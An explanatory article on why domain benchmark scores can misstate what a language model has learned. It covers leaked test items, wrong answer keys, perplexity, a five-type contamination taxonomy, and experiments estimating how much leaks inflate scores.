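# Benchmark contamination and mismatched knowledge coverage: why domain test scores misstate what a language model has learned

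## What does a domain benchmark score measure?

A domain benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to gauge how much a language model knows about one field, such as medicine, law or economics. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people use them to choose a model for specialist work. The best-known collection is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as Truong notes in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

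A domain benchmark score can misstate what a model has learned. Test questions may have leaked into the model's training text, which raises the score without the model knowing more about the field. The test may also cover facts that the training text never contained, or leave out most of the facts that it did contain.

### How a model learns from text

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model on a very large body of text, the training corpus. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that token slightly more probable in that context.

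A language model learns facts from its training text rather than having people enter them one by one. If the corpus contains many sentences like "milk fever in dairy cows follows a fall in blood calcium", training gradually adjusts the model so that "calcium" becomes a likely continuation of the words before it. With enough varied examples, the model can also use the fact to answer a question.

Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing model, with new text that usually comes from one field. A company might take a general model and train it further on veterinary handbooks. The model as it stood before this extra training is the base model, and any claim about what the handbooks taught has to start from what the base model could already do. (Many papers also use "base" for a model without training in following instructions, as opposed to a "chat" model.)

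### How answers become a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. In a domain benchmark, the phenomenon is knowledge of the field. Each question with its reference answer is an item, and the score is the share of items the model gets right.

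What counts as a right answer depends on the format. On MMLU, the model doesn't have to write anything. It assigns a score to each of the four options, and the highest-scoring option counts as its answer (Marie, *MMLU*, 2025). Free answers need a grader. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed, but exact matching can fail on trivial differences, such as rejecting "4.00" because the key has "4". Another language model can instead judge whether two answers are equivalent. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared such a judge with fixed rules on 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed 99.31 percent of the time. Whole numbers are easy to compare, though, and a judge has much more room for error when the answer is a sentence about a diagnosis.

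Multiple choice avoids the grading problem but rewards guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 55 percent then corresponds to knowing 40 percent of the answers.

The correction for blind guessing is only a rough guide, because models don't guess purely at random. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, showed that models favor some answer letters over others regardless of the question, which affects their MMLU results. When Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, shuffled the MMLU options or always put the correct answer under the same letter, the ranking of the models changed. They also cite work by Chandak and others in which models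 could often pick the correct option without seeing the question, presumably because the wording of the options gave it away.

A score also depends on what the model is given. In a closed-book test, the model sees only the question and must answer from its parameters. In an open-book test, it also receives the source text or can search for it. Open-book success shows that the model can read and use a passage, but it is weak evidence of what the model stored during training. Running the same item both ways helps diagnose failures. A model that fails closed-book but succeeds open-book understands the question but lacks the fact, or at least cannot retrieve it. If it fails both ways, its reasoning or the item itself may be faulty.

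### Three claims, three tests

Researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Domain scores pose a further problem because the same number can support quite different claims. Suppose a company continues pretraining a general model on a veterinary handbook and then announces a score of 72 percent on an animal-health exam. The score might mean that the model is competent in veterinary medicine, that it is better than a rival's model, or that it has learned the handbook.

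Measuring competence in a field requires items that represent its work, correct reference answers and an absolute standard to meet. Content validity is psychologists' term for how fully a test covers the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Tests built from convenient sources often lack it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

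Competence also means getting things right reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models succeeded on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants to get credit for a family.

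A test's content doesn't need to be as good to show that one model is better than another. An exam that is somewhat too easy, or has a few bad questions, may still rank two models correctly, since the flaw affects both. But both models must answer the same items under the same conditions, and the gap between their scores must be too large to be luck. On a 200-item exam, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the same model could easily score 56 or 64 on another 200 questions of the same kind. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. Leaked questions, unlike easy ones, may give only one of the two models an advantage, because the other may not have been trained on them.

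Equal scores also don't imply equal knowledge. Yang and a co-author (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66 percent of items.

The absolute score hardly matters to the claim that the model learned the handbook. A model that goes from 20 to 50 percent on questions about the handbook has learned a good deal from it, though it may still be a very poor veterinarian. A model that scores 90 percent both before and after training has shown no learning. The right test compares the trained model with its base model on items whose answers the handbook contains. It also includes items from outside the handbook, because the extra training may have improved the model's handling of the question format or damaged what it knew before. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) checks for such damage by testing models on the English-language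 MMLU after training them on Portuguese text from fields such as law and medicine. *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs* (Öncel, Bethge and colleagues, 2024) found that additional pretraining sometimes made models worse, and more so when the new text resembled the original training data.

### Facts in the corpus and facts in the test

Suppose, in the veterinary case, that the handbook covers farm animals and contains 1,000 separate facts. The exam covers animal health in general and has 200 items, each about one fact. The handbook contains 60 of the facts tested.

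| | Fact in the exam | Fact not in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact in the handbook** | 60 facts, e.g. milk fever in dairy cows follows a fall in blood calcium | 940 facts, e.g. sheep tolerate less copper than cattle |
| **Fact not in the handbook** | 140 facts, e.g. the sweetener xylitol is poisonous to dogs | The rest of veterinary knowledge, e.g. a chinchilla's teeth grow throughout its life |

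Two percentages describe the overlap. Benchmark coverage is the share of test items whose answers are in the corpus, here 60 of 200, or 30 percent. Corpus coverage is the share of the corpus's facts that the test asks about, here 60 of 1,000, or 6 percent. Either can be high while the other is low. A ten-question quiz taken entirely from the handbook would have 100 percent benchmark coverage but 1 percent corpus coverage.

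Suppose that guessing adds no points and that the base model knows 60 percent of the facts in every cell of the table. It scores 120 out of 200. Continued pretraining then teaches it half of the handbook facts it did not know, which is 200 new facts. Only 12 of them are in the exam, so the score rises from 60 to 66 percent. If the model also forgets 12 of the exam's facts about cats and dogs, the score stays at 60 percent, and anyone who looks only at the exam will conclude that the training achieved nothing. Even a model that learned the whole handbook and forgot nothing would score only 72 percent.

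The table sorts facts, but the corpus may also contain the test items themselves. The handbook may explain in a chapter on dairy cattle that milk fever follows a fall in blood calcium, and it may also have an appendix of practice questions that includes the exam's own question on milk fever, with its answer. A model that learned from the chapter has learned the fact itself, while a model that saw the appendix may simply reproduce the answer to a familiar string of words and fail when an examiner rewords the question. The leaked item is clearly contamination, meaning exposure to information that lets a model score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Whether the chapter could also count as contamination depends on what that ability is.

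### Perplexity

Researchers can also skip the questions and measure how well a model predicts a sample of text from the field. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

The term −log *p*ᵢ is the surprisal of one token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, needs no answer key, and uses the same prediction task as pretraining.

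Perplexity can misstate domain knowledge because it averages over all tokens. In a 20-token sentence about the cause of milk fever, one token, "calcium", might carry the only veterinary fact. A model that gives "calcium" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 19 tokens a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of about 2.4. If training raises "calcium" to 0.5, perplexity falls to 2.0. But perplexity also falls to about 2.0 if "calcium" stays at 0.01 and each of the other tokens rises to 0.61. In that case, the model has learned the style of veterinary prose but not the cause of milk fever.

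One remedy is to average over fewer tokens. Depending on the evaluation, *TiC-LM* (2025) computes perplexity over all tokens, only the answers to questions, or only proper nouns. Choosing better tokens does not solve another problem, which is that a model can be confident and wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves for a broad class of models that if a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The paper also finds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

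Perplexity seems to be a reasonable guide to large differences between models without instruction training, but a poor guide to what a particular round of domain training has taught. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, a fairly small open model, on twelve fields in succession and tracked its knowledge of artificial intelligence research. Perplexity showed no clear relation to their reference test, while a completion test that scored only domain terms followed it well. The reference test was itself a completion test, which probably helped the two agree. When they compared the economics knowledge of six models without instruction training, perplexity agreed well with the reference test.

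### Wrong answer keys

Wrong reference answers can also make a test misleading, regardless of a model's training data. The latest evidence on MMLU comes from a preprint of December 1, 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and identified 69 where all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61.

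One question was about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects the American economy. According to the answer key, both net exports and GDP fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are correct, because the purchase raises consumption and imports by the same amount, and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP.

Unanimous disagreement among the models is a good sign that a key is wrong, but it misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected 85 keys among the questions compared, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those original keys. Adding the 29 new errors that Yue and Vance found gives at least 114 wrong keys, about 2 percent of the questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presented MMLU-Redux, put the share of questions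 with errors of any kind, including unclear wording, at 6.49 percent overall and at 57 percent of those analyzed in virology. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is not proof without an expert check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

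Wrong answer keys matter most for scores near the top. If 2 percent of the keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge scores about 98 percent, and one that scores higher has probably memorized some of the errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the older benchmarks it examined, faulty questions accounted for most of the mistakes recorded for leading models. Making a test harder can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, increased the options per question from four to ten, which lowers the expected score from blind guessing to 10 percent. A language model wrote the extra options, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces several wrong keys to this step, including the key for a virology question that gained a second defensible answer.

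Wrong answer keys distort models' scores more than their rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical exam questions, an AI auditor flagged 125 questions as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, or as having an equally good alternative answer. Removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two tied models moved apart by 0.3 points. Some of that rise comes from how the questions were selected. The auditor mainly examined questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve had missed, and removing such questions would raise scores even if every key were right.

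## When does having read the source material count as contamination?

Contamination depends on both what the training corpus contains and what the examiner wants to measure. Suppose a model read about milk fever in a veterinary handbook and later correctly answers an exam question about its cause. If the examiner wants to know whether the model learned the handbook, the answer is good evidence, and the model had to read the chapter to have a fair chance. But the same answer is weak evidence that the model can work out what is wrong with a sick cow, because it may have only recalled the cause.

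### Two views of the same exposure

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, treated source exposure as harmless in one case and as possible contamination in another. The researchers searched the training corpus for passages that overlapped with their benchmarks. On three reading-comprehension tests, more than 90 percent of the items overlapped. In every case they inspected, the corpus contained the source passage but not the question and answer, so they concluded that the model had gained "only background information". They were more cautious about PIQA, a test of physical common sense, because the corpus included some of the web pages its question writers had used. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the PIQA items without overlap. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the overlapping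 items were easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the score with an asterisk.

The different treatment makes sense because the reading tests supply the passage with the question, so having read it before helps a model little, while PIQA supplies no passage. In a closed-book test of facts, it would be wrong to call a passage the model has read "background information", because it may state the answer.

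*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, also takes the lenient view. Its questions require a model to find and combine evidence from different parts of a long paper, so having seen some of the paper in training doesn't mean understanding it. The paper adds that newer models don't consistently score higher, as they should if memorization were the main cause of success. This second argument is weak because models released at different times differ in much more than their training data.

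How much reading a source helps a model seems to depend on the form of the question. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of questions from mathematics and physics papers. For the first, they blanked out terms in a paper's abstract. For the second, they had a language model turn the paper's theorems into problems that take at least five steps to solve. They then compared each model's accuracy on papers from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. On the multi-step problems, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on the later papers, which they could not have read. On blanks from an existing collection of mathematics papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the later ones.

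Reading an abstract therefore seems to help a model complete it, but reading a theorem does not visibly help it solve a long problem based on that theorem. The evidence is not conclusive, because the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points when Zhang and colleagues took the blanks from their own collection of papers, and because the two kinds of questions drew on different parts of each paper.

### Five types of contamination

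*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) accommodates both views by counting access to information as contamination only when it lets a model bypass the claimed ability. It distinguishes five types of contamination by what leaks and which precautions fail to stop the leak.

| Type | What leaks | Example for a veterinary exam | Precaution that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The item itself | The handbook's appendix contains the exam's question on milk fever, with its answer | Filtering out identical wording, if the leaked copy is a paraphrase |
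| **Derivative** | The material behind the item | The corpus contains the case report from which an examiner wrote the question | Keeping the exam private |
| **Temporal** | The later outcome | A question asks whether an outbreak will spread, and the corpus contains news that it did | Checking the sources behind the question, which all predate the outcome |
| **Distributional** | The pattern of the items | The corpus contains thousands of drug-dose problems with the same steps and other numbers | Writing new questions after the cutoff |
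| **Acquired** | The answer, during the test | A model with web access finds the answer key | Any control on the training corpus |

Angulo and colleagues call a leak direct if keeping the test private would have prevented it, and derivative if it would not have. Paraphrased and translated test items count as direct leaks, though filters that compare wording often miss them.

### Derivative contamination

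Derivative contamination is a particular problem in expert fields, where examiners usually take their reference answers from published work. For example, a medical case report describes a patient's symptoms and test results and then gives the diagnosis. An examiner removes the diagnosis, turns the rest into a question and keeps the question private. A model trained on the report may still connect the unusual combination of findings with the published diagnosis.

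Angulo and colleagues go too far in treating their example of a private clinical-genomics benchmark, built from published case reports, as contaminated from the moment of its creation. A report that appeared after a model's cutoff cannot have been in its pretraining data, and a model trained on a report once may retain nothing useful from it. Still, the examiner cannot assume that a correct answer came from reasoning about the patient.

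They also found no earlier label for this type, but two earlier works come close. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) used "raw text contamination" for cases where a model has seen the original text without the test annotations. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, described a "semantic level" of contamination that includes text from the same source as the benchmark.

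One precaution is to write questions only from sources that the models cannot have read. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,605 questions from 1,407 recent case reports, and they plan to update the test twice a year. It needs the updates because a report that is new to today's models may be in the training corpus of next year's.

The year recorded for a case report is usually that of the printed issue, but the text may have appeared online months earlier, so finding out when it became public takes some care. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes a dermatology test built from case reports that first became public in 2025 or later, after the cutoffs of all the models it tested. The researchers looked for the earliest public date of each of 1,372 candidate reports, including any preprint, and dropped 96 (7 percent)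 whose text had been public before 2025. The final test has 998 questions from 893 reports.

Another precaution is to write questions whose answers no single source states. A model that has read one report on a drug and another on a disease must still combine them to predict how the drug will affect animals with that disease. This works only if nobody has already published the answer.

### Later outcomes, familiar patterns and answers found during the test

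Temporal contamination mostly affects tests of prediction and discovery. An examiner might ask a model to predict which gene causes a disease, using only the evidence available in 2015. If researchers found the gene in 2019 and the model's training data runs to 2025, the model can recall the discovery.

Even a partial memory can raise a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the estimate the model would give without the leak to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and the squared error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, by (1 − *w*)². Suppose a model without leaked information would have put the chance of a recession at 40 percent, and the recession happened. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If vague memories of later news move the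 forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The calculation doesn't cover memories that mislead the model.

In distributional contamination, a model hasn't seen the test items themselves but has seen many others with the same pattern. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of grade-school mathematics, where a model that has seen three problems of one kind may have to reason through a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues suggest altering names and numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, with the changes fixed before anyone scores the model. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the model probably relied on the pattern. For a practical skill, familiarity isn't always a fault. A veterinarian who has calculated thousands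 of doses also knows the pattern, which is fine as long as the answer is still right when the animal's weight changes.

Acquired contamination requires access to the web or other tools, so it can't occur in a closed-book test without tools. Anthropic found some on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After improved checks flagged 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a similar correction, dated March 6, 2026, from 82.62 to 82.07 percent.

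The five types are harder to apply than they look. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read developers' model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and rate how fully each document covered eight topics, five of which were the types of contamination. The median weighted kappa between the coders across the eight topics was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When one coder repeated some of the work, kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

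For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code 79 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.00. Almost none of the documents discussed the subject, so the coders could agree by repeatedly marking it "absent", whether or not they understood the category. For acquired contamination, more than half of the remaining disagreements were about whether the category applied to the evaluation. The coders judged what documents disclosed, so the study doesn't directly show whether two people would assign the same leak to the same type. Until someone tests that, it is safer to use the taxonomy as a checklist of possible leaks than as a way to count them.

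### Why a newer test does not settle the matter

To avoid leaks, an examiner can write a new test from material published after the models' training cutoffs. If the dates are right, neither the items nor their sources can have been in the training corpus. But a model may still do worse on the new test than on an old one for reasons unrelated to leaks.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected clinical cases from online medical communities and found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. They attribute the drops to both contamination and outdated knowledge. The comparison cannot separate the two, because a model may also fail a new case if doctors have changed the treatment since its cutoff. Missing knowledge explains at least part of the problem, since all six models tested on cases from January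 2026 did better with access to retrieved medical texts. GLM-4.5, for example, rose from 16.2 to 20.5 percent.

A similar drop can appear when leakage is impossible. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Relative to a human crowd's forecasts, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, probably because a model's training data contains more about the circumstances of events close to its cutoff.

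The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items whose sources appeared after the model's cutoff as on earlier ones. That is some evidence against memorization, but the later items may have been easier, and the newest models had very few of them, with only three for GPT-5.4.

Even a test with no leaked items or sources may favor a model that has read a great deal of similar material. The best evidence comes from programs that forecast numbers instead of producing text. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared thirteen forecasting methods, six of them pretrained models, on Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. All six models came out before January 1, 2026, and all the test data came from after that date, so no model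 could have memorized them.

The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best one had 28 percent lower error than the best classical method. On electricity, a classical method ranked first. Regular seasonal patterns and noisiness did not explain the differences, so the researchers examined the models' training data. Wikipedia page views dominate the training corpus of the TimesFM model family, with roughly 100 billion data points up to late 2023.

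To see whether this mattered, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series and compared TimesFM with another model family, Chronos. TimesFM's average rank was 0.53 places better than Chronos's on Wikipedia page views, but only 0.09 places better on the other series. Both families forecast the same series, so the difference could not have arisen because some series were easier or harder for all models.

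This association does not prove that the training corpus caused the advantage. TimesFM's design may happen to suit the sudden spikes in Wikipedia traffic, and the paper doesn't say how much of that traffic Chronos trained on. The effect is also modest. The researchers report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.13, which means that TimesFM's advantage over Chronos would be larger on a random Wikipedia series than on a random other series about 56 percent of the time, with ties split evenly.

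If the advantage does come from the corpus, whether it is a fault depends on how the developer describes the model. Someone who wants to forecast Wikipedia traffic benefits from a model trained on so much of it. But the same result would be misleading as evidence that the model can forecast any kind of series, including kinds absent from its training data.

### Deciding from the claim

The same reasoning gives a rule for domain benchmarks. Source overlap is a fault if the claim that the score is supposed to support would be false had the model answered every item by recalling what the item's sources said. Otherwise, overlap is acceptable, and it is required when the claim is that the model learned a particular corpus.

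| Claim | Would recall from the source be enough? | Source overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned this handbook | Yes, since the claim is about what the handbook taught it | Required |
| The model knows the facts of veterinary medicine | Yes, since students also learn them from books | Acceptable |
| The model can diagnose cases it has never met | No | A fault |
| The model can predict outcomes or make discoveries | No | A fault |

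For all four claims, the corpus should exclude the test items and their answers. The first claim still requires a comparison with the base model's score.

Whether a comparison between models should control for what they were trained on depends on its purpose. A buyer who wants the better veterinary model shouldn't object that one of them was trained on more veterinary books, since that may be why it is better. But to find out which training method works better, a researcher has to train both models on the same books.

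Applying the rule also requires knowing what the corpus contains. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders check, and Angulo and colleagues recommend that whoever publishes a score record "unknown" in that case. When the corpus is unknown, a claim about diagnosing unfamiliar cases is in doubt, and a claim about learning the corpus cannot be tested because nobody can tell which items the model had a chance to learn.

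For a model whose training text ends before 2025, the dermatology test's 998 questions test diagnosis of cases the model has not read about. If a developer continues pretraining that model on the 893 reports, the questions can instead test how much the model learned from them.

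## How much do leaked test questions raise a score?

A leaked test question does not always raise a score, because the model might have answered it correctly anyway or may have retained nothing from seeing it. Suppose 40 of the 200 items on the veterinary exam were in the training corpus with their answers, and the model gets 36 of those 40 right. If it would have got 24 of them right without the leak, the leak added 12 correct answers, or 6 percentage points.

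Researchers can search the corpus to find out whether it contained a test question, at least for exact copies, but the search doesn't measure how much the leak changed the score. For that, they need to know how the same model would have scored without the leak, which they can't observe in a finished model. They have to estimate it from other questions or train a second model for comparison.

### Letting a model run on

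Researchers can sometimes show that a test was in a model's training corpus without access to the corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) did this for four openly available models without instruction training. Examiners usually give such a model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and cut off its output after the answer. In this study, the researchers let it keep writing. A model that has only picked up the format should invent more questions of the same kind. Some of the models instead wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them.

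An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Capitals and spacing could differ, but a paraphrase did not count. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just a working one. After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble" in one.

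The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. OpenBookQA, in the table below, is a set of 500 elementary science questions.

| Model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base** | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
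| **MiMo-V2.5-Base** | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| **Hy3-preview-Base** | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base** | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The evidence that it trained on these tests is about as strong as anyone outside the company could get, because it reproduced hundreds of questions in the right order, which is hard to explain any other way.

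A model can sometimes reproduce a test item it did not see in training. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models reproduced 12.6 to 14.4 percent of its items, and the researchers do not regard this as evidence of a leak. Their adjusted averages still deduct these items, which accounts for more than a third of the small drops in DeepSeek's and Hy3's averages.

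The test can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8 percent of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1 percent of the problems count as leaked because its solutions did not match the reference solutions. As a result, its adjusted score is 78.66 percent on HumanEval+ and 3.66 percent on HumanEval.

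### Why marking leaked items wrong overcorrects

The Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as wrong. On OpenBookQA, this lowers ERNIE's score from 98.60 to 14.20 percent, which is worse than random guessing among four options. The other three models had no detected leaks on this test and scored between 88 and 96 percent, so ERNIE could surely have answered many of the leaked questions without having seen them.

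The published figures allow a rough alternative estimate for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For ERNIE, 155 of the 448 items had leaked. It answered 118 of those correctly (76 percent) and 147 of the other 293 (50 percent). If it had done no better on the leaked items than on the rest, it would have scored about 50 percent instead of 59. On that assumption, the leak added 9 points, whereas the Anti-Hack score subtracts 26.

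This estimate is reliable only if the two groups of items are equally hard and the 293 were not in the training data. The second condition is doubtful, because a model may have been trained on an item without reciting it when tested. The problem is much worse on OpenBookQA. ERNIE can recite 427 of the 500 questions, so it was probably trained on the other 73 too. Because it got 71 of those 73 right, the same calculation, which treats them as unleaked, suggests that the leak added only about one point.

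A developer who controls the training corpus can use a better method, proposed in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), and plant some test items in known numbers of copies. The developer can then use the gain on those items to estimate how much to subtract for accidental leaks. The researchers tried this in a simulation with models from *Hubble* (2025), a project that trained language models in pairs, one on a standard corpus and one on the same corpus with test items and other material added. The corrected score should match the standard model's score. Outsiders can't use the method on a finished model, and the developer can no longer use the planted items as test questions.

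### An experiment with private facts

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure directly by inventing facts no model could already know and controlling which model saw them. In each of 2,048 tasks, the model picks one of four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. The task describes what the value will do, but the correct value is recorded only in a private list, so skill does not help. A program inserts the model's choice, runs the completed code and checks what it does. Before the experiment, Singh ran all four versions of every task to confirm that exactly one passed all the checks.

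Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. Adapter A learned the private facts for half of the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. Both also received the same kind of background material, in equal amounts. Every task therefore has one adapter that saw its answer and one that did not, and Singh compared the two on that same task:

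$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\bar{Y}_{f}^{\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_{f}^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Here *F* is the set of tasks in one domain, and each *Ȳ* is the share of 16 attempts at task *f* that one adapter got right. If the exposed adapter succeeds 6 times and the other 4 times, the task contributes 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points, to the average. Both adapters attempt the same tasks and had the extra training, so differences in task difficulty and any general effect of that training cancel out.

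| Model | Domain | Without exposure | With exposure | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) |
| **Mistral 7B** | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) |

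Exposure raised accuracy in all four cases, even when Singh reworded the tasks. The larger model gained more than the smaller one on database queries but less on Python, so even this tightly controlled experiment doesn't provide a single correction for other scores.

Subtracting 3 to 11 points from a real benchmark score based on these results would be a mistake. The models started at chance because the facts were private. On a real exam, a model already knows many of the answers, and a leak can't raise its score on those questions. The exposure was also unusually heavy and late. Each adapter saw each of its facts 64 times, in two formats, just before the test.

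Even so, the models seem to have retained only roughly 4 to 14 percent of the facts, after correcting the four gains for blind guessing. Singh also chose how strongly each adapter influenced the model and how randomly the model sampled its answers, and different choices would presumably have produced different gains. The intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs, because Singh trained each adapter only once.

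### How many copies it takes

Other experiments vary how many times a model sees a leaked question. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models on web text mixed with questions from seven tests, including MMLU, and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model in the table read about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for a fixed computing budget under the "Chinchilla" rule.

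| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **124 million** | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| **350 million** | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| **1.6 billion** | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by almost 16. Larger models memorize more from the same exposure. When both models were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the smallest gained 5 points and the largest gained 20.

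A single copy of a test question in the training data can raise a score. In *Hubble*, models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three tests after training on the questions once. They improved little or not at all on unseen questions from the same tests, so they had memorized the answers without getting better at the task.

A leak needs many more copies to raise a score when the model must write out a full solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy barely changed with up to 10 copies but jumped to near its maximum at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies were about 2 percent of its training data, far more than in an ordinary accidental leak.

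The test format probably explains much of the contrast. On a multiple-choice test, a slight memory may be enough for the model to pick the right option. On MATH, the model has to reproduce a whole memorized solution, often hundreds of tokens long.

A small leak may also not show up in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most models trained on just one copy of the test text predicted it better than uncontaminated models could with any amount of computing power. That limit for uncontaminated models assumes that the trend across model sizes continues. With one copy, the better prediction did not yet produce correct answers.

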